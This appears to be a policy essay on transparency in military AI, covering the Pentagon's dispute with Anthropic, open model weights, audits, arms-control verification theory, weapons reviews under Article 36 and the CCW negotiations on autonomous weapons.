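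By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to Constantin, and officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Other parts of the government kept working with the company. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

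#### Who should decide

The Pentagon's supporters make a serious argument about democracy. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks a company that has become part of military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because the people who decide on war should answer to voters. Michael added a practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time for an exception, which no commander would want to do during an attack.

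Anthropic replied that it had never tried to limit a particular operation and that the two limits reflected what it knew about how its models fail. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. She also agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. The two sides largely agreed on that point, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company.

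Neither side proposed a way to check the limits. Anthropic's policy was only a contractual promise, and the company could not have detected a breach. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the two limits, the public would have had to trust it to keep them. A supplier's refusal also matters, but mainly as a signal. A researcher quoted by Hiebert fears a "race to the bottom" in which contracts go to whichever company first drops its limits, and suppliers that object in private can be replaced without anyone outside noticing.

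The lawsuits made a good deal public. Anthropic saw the documents behind the Pentagon's decision only after it sued, and the courts later released the private emails between Amodei and Michael. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, read them as showing that the fight was over limits on use. But lawsuits are an unreliable way to get such information, because most suppliers don't want to lose a customer by suing it.

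### The argument against open models

Opponents of openness have a good example in Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta lets anyone download. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. They had trained the model further on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. But Meta could not stop it, because the company cannot recall a downloaded model that runs on the user's own machines.

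On this view, a company that publishes its model's weights lets every army in the world use what it paid to develop. A rival needs only some data of its own and avoids paying for the training. The company cannot correct the published model, monitor its use or withdraw it after an abuse. A company that keeps its weights secret can refuse a customer, as Anthropic did, but once it has delivered a model to a classified network, it has little more control over it than Meta has over the models it publishes.

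The ChatBIT case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Chinese team used a small model that was already out of date, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT as demonstrated, with no sign that any unit had adopted it. China also has strong open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, so withholding Llama today would probably do little to hinder its armed forces. The same list includes Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI built for command and targeting. Meta opened its models to US defence agencies and their contractors within days of the Reuters report.

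Closing the models also makes their faults harder to find. Outside researchers can examine an open model for weaknesses, test it in conditions its developer never thought of and publish the results. They can test a closed model only as far as the company allows, and they usually can't test a military version at all. The fewer people who test a targeting model, the more likely soldiers are to be the first to find its faults. Open weights do not solve this completely, because a company can publish them without disclosing anything about its training data.

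Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, go further and call restrictions on AI hardware and software futile as a way to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. They note that Russia's Lancet drone tracks targets with a small Nvidia computer that anyone could buy. They would regulate weapons research and military datasets instead of general models. This seems more sensible, since a general model becomes weapons AI only when someone adds data on targets. The argument is less convincing for the most capable models, which may need very little extra training to be useful to an army. Keeping the weights of those models secret at least delays the spread of weapons AI, although nobody has measured by how much.

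### What the White House Accord would reveal

The newest promise of outside scrutiny is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Anthropic signed four days after losing its appeal against the Pentagon.

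The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves. In December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with standards for internal controls and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in strict rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair when companies choose and pay their auditors.

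Good auditors could still learn something relevant to military work without a company disclosing any military secret. They could check how well the company protects its weights from foreign spies, whether it tests government versions of a model as thoroughly as commercial ones, and whether its board hears about failures.

Auditors would learn much less about how the armed forces use the models. Anthropic does not know what officers have done with Claude Gov, so it could not tell an auditor. The records are on the Pentagon's networks, and the Pentagon has not promised to open them to the companies' auditors. Palantir, which runs the Maven system, has not signed the accord. An auditor with a security clearance might see more of a company's classified work but could not publish it.

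The contracts would be easier to make public. Parliaments and the public would learn a lot from the clauses that state what the armed forces may do with a model and who checks that they comply. The Anthropic lawsuits made two such limits public without disclosing any targets. A government could publish the equivalent clauses from its contracts with other suppliers, but the auditing commitments would not require it to.

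## Why can openness that reassures a rival also endanger the state that offers it?

A rival that doubts a published policy or contract clause will want to check it, which requires access. For the drone in the earlier example, mission logs could prove that a commander approves every search area, but they would also show the rival where the drones search, how long they stay in the air and how often they fail, all of which it could use in a war.

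Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. Weapons are expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016), so two rivals could often both gain by agreeing to limit them. The usual explanation for why they seldom agree is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse to let the other side look wherever it likes, which would prove that they are not cheating.

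### A deal without inspectors

The model has two states, A and B, where B is considering a new weapon and A wants to prevent it. They share something they both want, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period. In every period, A either takes a costly step against B, such as an attack or an arms build-up, or offers B a share. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, conflict follows. If B accepts, it can still invest secretly in the weapon.

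B's investment in a weapon succeeds only some of the time. If it succeeds, A finds out at once, because B gains bargaining power by revealing the weapon. If it fails, A may or may not notice the attempt. While B stays closed, A has only its own spies and satellites to detect a failed attempt, and inspectors would improve its chances.

Without a deal, B arms and keeps A out. Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix that B keeps A out even though A already knows B is arming. B does so only because A could use what it saw against B in a conflict.

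Under a deal, B gives up the weapon and A offers it a larger share, which B loses if A catches it cheating. This can work without inspectors if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[WnB − VpB]

The symbols mean the following:

- δ, between 0 and 1, is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today.
- λ is the chance that an investment succeeds within one period, and k is its cost.
- τc is the chance that A notices an investment while B is closed.
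- S is the surplus, or what the two states together save by keeping the deal. It equals the value of everything they will ever share, 1/(1 − δ), minus VpA and VpB, which are what A and B would each have left if the deal broke down.
- WnB is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, which also sets what it could demand in peace.

The right side is B's temptation to arm, which equals the gain from arming multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost. The left side is the most that A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because the weapon appears or because A notices a failed attempt.

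Suppose, purely for illustration, that δ is 0.95, so that everything the two states will ever share is worth 20 today. Let λ and k both be 0.1, the surplus 2, and B's gain from arming (WnB − VpB) 8. The right side is then −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.66, and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τc. The deal holds if τc is at least about 0.275 per period. A could miss more than two-thirds of the failed attempts and B would still comply, because it has a valuable deal to lose.

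If B could arm twice as fast, with λ at 0.2, A would need a detection chance of about 0.68. This is a problem for limits on software, since a state may be able to turn a permitted system into a prohibited one with an update. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because a warship is large and doesn't resemble anything in civilian use.

### How inspections can break the deal

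Suppose A's spies give it only a 0.1 chance of detecting cheating by B, so that a deal needs inspectors. If the inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, some level of partial openness would always make a deal possible, however much B stood to gain by cheating.

Real inspectors see more than that. They may learn where a base is weak or how many missiles it holds, which raises WoA, the value that A can expect from a conflict while B is open. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, A must be likely enough to catch B. The condition is the same as before, except that τo, the detection chance when B is open, replaces τc, and that VpA and VpB change if A would now rather fight than simply end the deal. Under the security requirement, A must not learn so much that it prefers to exploit the information:

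1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here VcB is what B can expect without a deal if it is closed and still unarmed. Each state now has an alternative to the deal. A can attack while it has inside information, and B can expel the inspectors and arm openly. The deal must be worth at least as much to each state as its alternative, and in the example there is only 20 to share. (The 1 stands for the current period, which the two have already divided.)

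In the same example, suppose a conflict is worth 12 to A and 6 to B while B is closed, and B expects a conflict to be worth 14 to it once it has the weapon. The table shows what happens as inspections reveal more.

| What inspectors learn | Value of conflict to A and B | Detection chance needed | Left side of the security requirement (limit: 20) | Can a deal work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether B complies | 12 and 6 | 0.275 | 18.8 | Yes |
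| Some useful secrets | 13 and 5 | 0.33 | 19.7 | Yes |
| Many useful secrets | 14 and 4 | 0.39 | 20.7 | No |

In the last row, no division of the 20 satisfies both states, and B will turn the inspectors away even if it would gladly have given up the weapon. Leaks also mean that the deal needs a higher chance of detection, because a stronger A concedes less to B, which then has less reason to keep to the deal. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm and inspect each other.

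The model assumes that both states know every number in it, and that A is unsure only whether B has invested. With weapons AI, neither side can know how much advantage a better AI system would bring, or how much a rival could infer from a log file. A cautious state would probably assume the worst, so deals may be even rarer than the model implies.

### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to find and destroy its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed the inspectors anyway, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

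Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspections to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime.

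This explains why Iraq obstructed visits to palaces and security offices in particular. Coe and Vaynman's claim that Iraq would otherwise have opened up and avoided the war is less certain. Saddam and his advisers also came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, so they saw little to gain by cooperating. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, whereas in the model A knows how dangerous inspections are for B. Rivals that misjudge each other's fears may therefore miss a possible deal.

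The years between the world wars allow a cleaner comparison, because the same governments considered limits on ships, aircraft and armies at about the same time. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about any new one. Aircraft were harder to limit, because factories could switch from commercial planes to bombers, and France insisted on inspections. Allied inspectors had already shown in Germany that inspections could work, but Germany had lost a war and could not refuse them.

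Britain did refuse inspections, and its cabinet papers show why. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a condition the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspections would have shown France that Britain could not honour its promise to help against a German attack. These papers are probably the best evidence for the theory, since officials wrote them at the time for their colleagues. They also show that a state may want to hide a weakness, even from a friend. A government that has exaggerated what its weapons AI can do would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

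In 1951 the CIA estimated that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but put more American secrets at risk. In the early 1980s the United States nevertheless proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, and officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in America. According to Coe and Vaynman, critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have admitted Soviet inspectors even to the factory that makes the breakfast cereal. The two countries settled for narrower access in the 1987 treaty. At one Soviet factory, for example, inspectors could use a sensor to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones without opening the canisters.

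Soviet leaders had also changed their minds. In a 1986 debate about conventional forces, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe. The Politburo overruled him. Political leaders had concluded that the military was resisting more to hide incompetence than to protect the country. The model treats each state as a single actor, so it cannot distinguish a danger to the country from an embarrassment to its generals. When a defence ministry objects to openness about AI, parliament should try to work out which of these is at stake.

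Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. These cases are therefore important, but the figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since some of these governments would have kept arming anyway.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares dual-use technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them (integration). If the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, a close look reveals more about other forces and products.

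Since about 1970, long-range missiles have been easy to tell from space rockets, and both have few uses. The superpowers agreed on several limits on these missiles. A nuclear plant's purpose is harder to judge, because the plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear facilities are separate from other military activity, so a state can admit inspectors without exposing the rest of its forces. Warships and combat aircraft are widespread but easy to recognise, and states either relied on their own intelligence to monitor them or kept inspections narrow.

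The technologies hardest to control are widespread and have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Space technology entered it in the 1970s, when spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. In the first round, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose enough to "create an unacceptable risk".

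Vaynman and Volpe studied 29 episodes involving 24 technologies and coded 23 of them as strongly supporting the theory. That count is probably too high. For example, they coded motor vehicles as strong support because states never agreed to limit them, but few governments are likely to have wanted limits.

The two papers that Vaynman co-wrote also differ on why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missile launchers in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. By the early 1970s long-range missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites of their own. Both changes probably helped. The later explanation is more hopeful for AI because it suggests that states could make verification easier by keeping military and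 civilian systems separate, though they would lose some of the savings from sharing data centres, models and staff.

### Where weapons AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006 onwards. Commercial competition made small drones cheap, and many military models now look the same as civilian ones. To verify a limit on armed drones, inspectors might have to enter civilian factories, where they could learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, as well as trade secrets about power systems.

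A rule on autonomous weapons would also require inspectors to tell one military use from another, a distinction this scheme does not measure. The Harpy is easy to tell from a civilian product, but two military drones can look identical from the outside and differ only in whether the software waits for an operator's approval. The evidence of that difference would be in the software or the mission records.

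Targeting software such as Maven or Habsora is harder still. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only support or improve other weapons, which rules out most military AI, so their view of AI is a forecast rather than a finding. They expect any signs of military use to lie deep in the source code, and states to refuse access because the code could expose other forces or commercial products. This seems right for targeting software. Satellites can't photograph it, and an inspector who checked how long officers spent on each proposed target might also see what they planned to bomb.

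Large training runs are easier to see, at least at first, because they need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a state may hide or disperse its data centres, and that finding one does not show how its owner uses it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. They are large industrial sites, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector with enough data to measure a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power.

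Even a perfect check on large training runs would reveal little about drones, because their narrow onboard models need far less computing power. Such a check would be more relevant to the general models behind targeting software.

Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting how states use technologies in the dead zone rather than which ones they own. Outsiders can sometimes observe use without entering a factory. They might notice, for example, that a drone had attacked outside an agreed area. But they can respond only after the damage is done. They would also struggle to tell from the wreckage whether a person or a machine had chosen the target, which is usually the main question with autonomous weapons.

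### When better monitoring means better spying

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the trade-off. A neutral third party could inspect and report only on compliance, although the CIA's use of UN inspections in Iraq is a good reason to doubt this. Better sensors could make inspectors unnecessary, which has already worked with satellites, and AI should help analysts get more out of satellite images. They also suggest that open societies should find it easier to make deals with each other because they have less to hide.

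Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, expects small satellites to make agreements more likely but AI to make them less likely. A satellite observes the same things with or without a treaty, so a treaty that relies on it creates no new danger. Tools used inside another state's facilities need what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, which means the inspected state can check what they collect. Engineers can fix a camera's resolution and direction, but a human inspector can look at something else, and nobody can check what the inspector remembers.

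AI makes it harder for an inspected state to control what it reveals, because a rival's software may be able to infer secrets from data that seems harmless. The state can no longer be sure which details to hide. The rival could try to reassure it by explaining what the software can infer, but doing so would disclose some of the rival's own secrets.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each would announce in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation and allow the other to monitor it. The agreement would give each country warning without limiting AI development. Chips might supply attestations, which are cryptographic evidence of the software they have run. A single attestation could reveal very little, but a long series might show how often a laboratory runs experiments.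 A rival could combine that series with power consumption, satellite images and hiring to estimate the laboratory's schedule. The rival could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

Daley fears that these problems would make each other worse. A state that expects its rival to draw such inferences will release less data, which leaves the rival less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state can then call it unverifiable and demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Technical evidence alone cannot settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963, for example, Washington wanted seven inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, and Moscow offered three.

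Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the compliance signal from the secret, so that the inspected state need not trust inspectors to ignore what they see. Experts would first specify what each source of data can reveal beyond compliance, then test how much leaks after repeated queries or when someone combines the answers with other data. The agreement would limit how long inspectors keep information and give the inspected state records of how they handled it. Ideally, inspectors would learn reliably whether a training run exceeded the limit, and nothing about the model or the training method. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, filterability would raise τo without raising WoA. The missile sensor of 1987 did this fairly well for one question at one factory.

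Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether anyone can do the same for AI against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, which is far from a working agreement. Filters would not stop intelligence agencies from combining the permitted answers with information from spies and satellites. Daley therefore expects filterability to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it. Filterability also cannot make states want an agreement, and a state that expects a lasting lead in AI may prefer to give no warning.

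Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. More efficient methods can produce a stronger model from a training run below the limit, and a model can gain new abilities from extra computation after training. Daley accepts that inspectors would have to change what they monitor as the technology develops. After each change, the two states would have to test again what the inspections reveal, and probably renegotiate how much disclosure they can accept.

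## What must states disclose about autonomous weapons today?

International law obliges states to disclose almost nothing about their autonomous weapons. Most states have to check for themselves whether a new weapon is lawful, but they can keep the answer secret. The United States requires its own officials to report much more, although most of that information stays inside the Pentagon or goes to Congress. Other promises of openness are voluntary, and in November 2026 states put off deciding whether any new rules should be binding.

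The closest thing to a general reporting duty is in the Arms Trade Treaty, whose members must report their exports and imports of major conventional weapons each year. They may leave out anything they consider commercially sensitive or sensitive for security reasons, and they need not report whether an exported missile or drone selects its own targets. The United States and Russia are not members.

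### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions with more than 170 member states, including Russia and China. Under its Article 36, a member that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also applies to new "means or methods" of warfare, which can include equipment that does not itself explode and new ways of using old equipment. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the protocol, though the United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

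Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then consider whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. They look at the weapon's normal or expected use and do not have to consider every possible misuse.

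To review the drone that hunts armoured vehicles, the lawyers would need to know how often it mistakes a bus or an ambulance for a troop carrier, and in what weather and terrain. They could not learn this from a description of the drone, so the quality of the review depends on the tests. They might then approve the drone only for open country, away from towns. Mexico's delegate made a similar point to the UN group in September 2026, saying that reviews are necessary to identify in advance the conditions for lawful use, according to a United Nations transcript.

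Researchers have usually counted about twenty or fewer states with a known, regular weapons review procedure. The true number may be higher, because states do not have to disclose theirs. A state that buys a drone must also carry out its own review, which may be difficult if the manufacturer treats the test data as a trade secret.

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would be legal, but not to publish its conclusion or show it to anyone. States have reason to keep the findings secret, as they do with other test results, because an honest review would list the weapon's weaknesses. Another article of the protocol requires members to send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it, which arguably include the rules for conducting reviews but not the findings. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell a careful review from a careless one, or from none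 at all. A state could at least announce the general conditions under which it approved a weapon, without giving the failure rates.

Some governments voluntarily share their methods for reviewing autonomous weapons. Australia convened meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025 where officials from different countries described how they conduct these reviews.

#### When software changes the weapon

A missile that passes its review stays much the same for years, but engineers may retrain a drone's recognition model every month. The December 2025 draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) recommended a new review of any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. This is sensible, but the people best placed to judge whether a change is significant are the developers who want to release it.

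It is harder to tell which equipment states must review when weapons operate in a network. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the definition that the group adopted in September 2026. Earlier drafts described weapons and components that were "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The final version covers weapons and components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a target, a separate program may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may attack. An hour later, the combination may be different. Sari concludes that equipment that is not a weapon might need an Article 36 review only because it could feed information to an autonomous weapon. It is not clear that states intended this, and the group's chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as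 the old.

If Sari is right, the definition could cover targeting software such as Maven. Such software normally falls outside the definition because an officer approves attacks. But the software might become part of an autonomous weapon system if someone connected it directly to a drone that attacks without waiting for approval.

### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The United States has had a public policy on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The current version was issued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a human to approve each attack, although people often assume it does.

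Under the 2023 text, a new autonomous weapon system needs approval from senior officials twice, in addition to the ordinary legal review:

| Stage | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

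Among other things, the officials must confirm that engineers have tested the system under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also confirm that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, that it will stop or ask the operator for instructions. If machine learning changes how the system behaves, the system has to go through testing again.

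The main exemption from this senior approval is for human-supervised systems, such as the Navy's close-in guns, that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attack. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

This procedure creates a lot of paperwork and so makes decisions more transparent internally, but the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish which weapons it has approved or why. Congress requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to report to them each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Committee members may therefore learn much more than voters do about these weapons.

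The directive is policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. If the secretary weakened it, the two reporting duties would survive because they are law, but they would only ensure that Congress was informed about the weaker procedure. This matters in the dispute with Anthropic because a supplier that relies on the Pentagon to follow "all lawful uses" is relying partly on rules that the Pentagon can change by itself.

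### What states decided in Geneva

Treaty supporters spent 2026 trying to turn the UN group's work into negotiations on a binding protocol to the CCW. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. In October, Peru's ambassador proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

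The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened at the Review Conference in November. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a protocol. By the last night, the "protocol" had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

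The expert group will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to the legal news service Jurist. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Løvold, who clearly sympathizes with the treaty's supporters, saw it as a process that Russia or the United States could veto at any later stage. Both descriptions can be true, since the mandate commits states to drafting a text.

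#### Why the United States and Russia resisted

In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already supplies the prohibitions and regulations that autonomous weapons need. In its view, states still have to spell out how those rules apply and how armed forces can implement them, and it has offered its own draft articles for this purpose.

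A year earlier, the State Department had told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument, because states still had basic disagreements. The outlet summarised the American fear that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it. This is the strongest argument against a treaty, because a state that ignored the rules would be hard to catch. It is a weaker argument against disclosure, because a state can describe its review procedure without giving up any weapon, whether or not its rivals do the same.

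Russia also argued that existing law is enough, according to Jurist. It cited a 2024 working paper in which it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. According to hearsay among delegates, the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

States can read even an agreed text narrowly, as Turkey did in September, according to a United Nations transcript. By then several paragraphs used the word "must", including the one on legal reviews. Turkey accepted them only as a reminder of duties that each state already has, and pointed out that it had never joined Additional Protocol I. On this reading, the paragraph on reviews adds no duty for states that, like Turkey, are outside the protocol. A separate United Nations transcript records that the chair had earlier deleted another paragraph because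 of a similar dispute over wording. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

#### Why most states and the campaigners want a treaty

The supporters include countries with large armed forces. France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan were among the 44 sponsors of Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025). An earlier joint statement by 42 countries called the group's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", and by September 2026 more than 70 states had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the Review Conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Those open to negotiating may include governments that would not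 sign the result.

Their main argument is that the laws of war assume people make the decisions. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives examples. A machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, so the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would also limit these weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. If an army used a civilian bus to carry troops for one afternoon, a machine could still treat the bus as a target after it had gone back to carrying passengers. Neither restriction was in the draft that states took into their last session.

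Campaigners also objected to earlier drafts treating safeguards as recommendations. The December draft said that states "should", in addition to their legal obligations, carry out reviews, test their weapons and train operators. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) pointed out that Article 36 already makes reviews compulsory for many states, and argued that the other safeguards should not carry less weight than the rest of the text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted the whole list to form the basis of legal rules. After the September session, Human Rights Watch thought the final report understated what states had agreed on but was still good enough to start negotiations.

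These arguments are mostly about control over weapons, and a win for the supporters would not by itself have made states much more open with outsiders. The December draft required states to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might have broken the law. It did not require them to tell other states or the public about those incidents, or about which autonomous weapons they have.

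Negotiators could add such a duty. The CCW's amended protocol on landmines already requires its members, including the United States, Russia and China, to report every year on matters such as their legislation and how they meet the protocol's technical requirements. The separate Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 also makes members declare how many mines of each type they hold. Its supporters negotiated it outside the CCW because they could not get a ban by consensus, and Løvold expects supporters of rules on autonomous weapons to look for a similar route. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because of the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably produce good reports mainly from the states whose weapons cause the least concern.

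### Voluntary promises and the REAIM summit

Since 2023, a smaller group of governments has met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. SEPOS, the Swiss state secretariat for security policy, described the summit's aims as raising awareness and advancing practical measures.

The summit's text contains principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. It encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI at home, as far as national security allows. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it. They included Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Canada and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. Support has fallen since the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, when about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed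 that summit's text.

States that endorse the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 similarly promise to keep their AI auditable by their own personnel and to release "appropriate information" on how they carry out the declaration's measures. Each state decides what is appropriate. These texts give a rival nothing it could rely on, but a parliament can use them to ask its government what it has released and why it has released so little.

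### What states could tell one another

Several researchers have proposed confidence-building measures that would give outsiders more specific information without waiting for a treaty. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published the best-known list in 2021 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They suggest that states publicly explain how they test military AI and that they share research on making it safe. They also propose an agreement on incidents between autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement that set rules for warships meeting at sea.

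Under that agreement, states would tell one another how their autonomous craft behave in an encounter, such as how close they come to another ship and how they respond to a warning. States could also mark craft as uncrewed or as operating autonomously, and declare some areas off limits to such craft. A navy would gain from this even if it distrusted its rival, since neither side wants a software fault to start a war. The information is also fairly safe to share, because it helps a rival avoid a collision without revealing how the craft recognises a target. A rival might still exploit the predictable behaviour, perhaps by blocking a drone ship that it knows will always turn aside.

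UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, has studied confidence-building measures for military AI since 2022. The measures under discussion are more diplomatic than technical. States might exchange their national strategies and doctrines, explain how they define basic terms, describe their approach to testing and legal review, and name an official whom other states can call after an incident. States already do some of this for cyber security, where the UN has kept a directory of contact points since 2024. Most governments could provide this information immediately, but much of it would be general, and a state's published strategy might not match what it builds.

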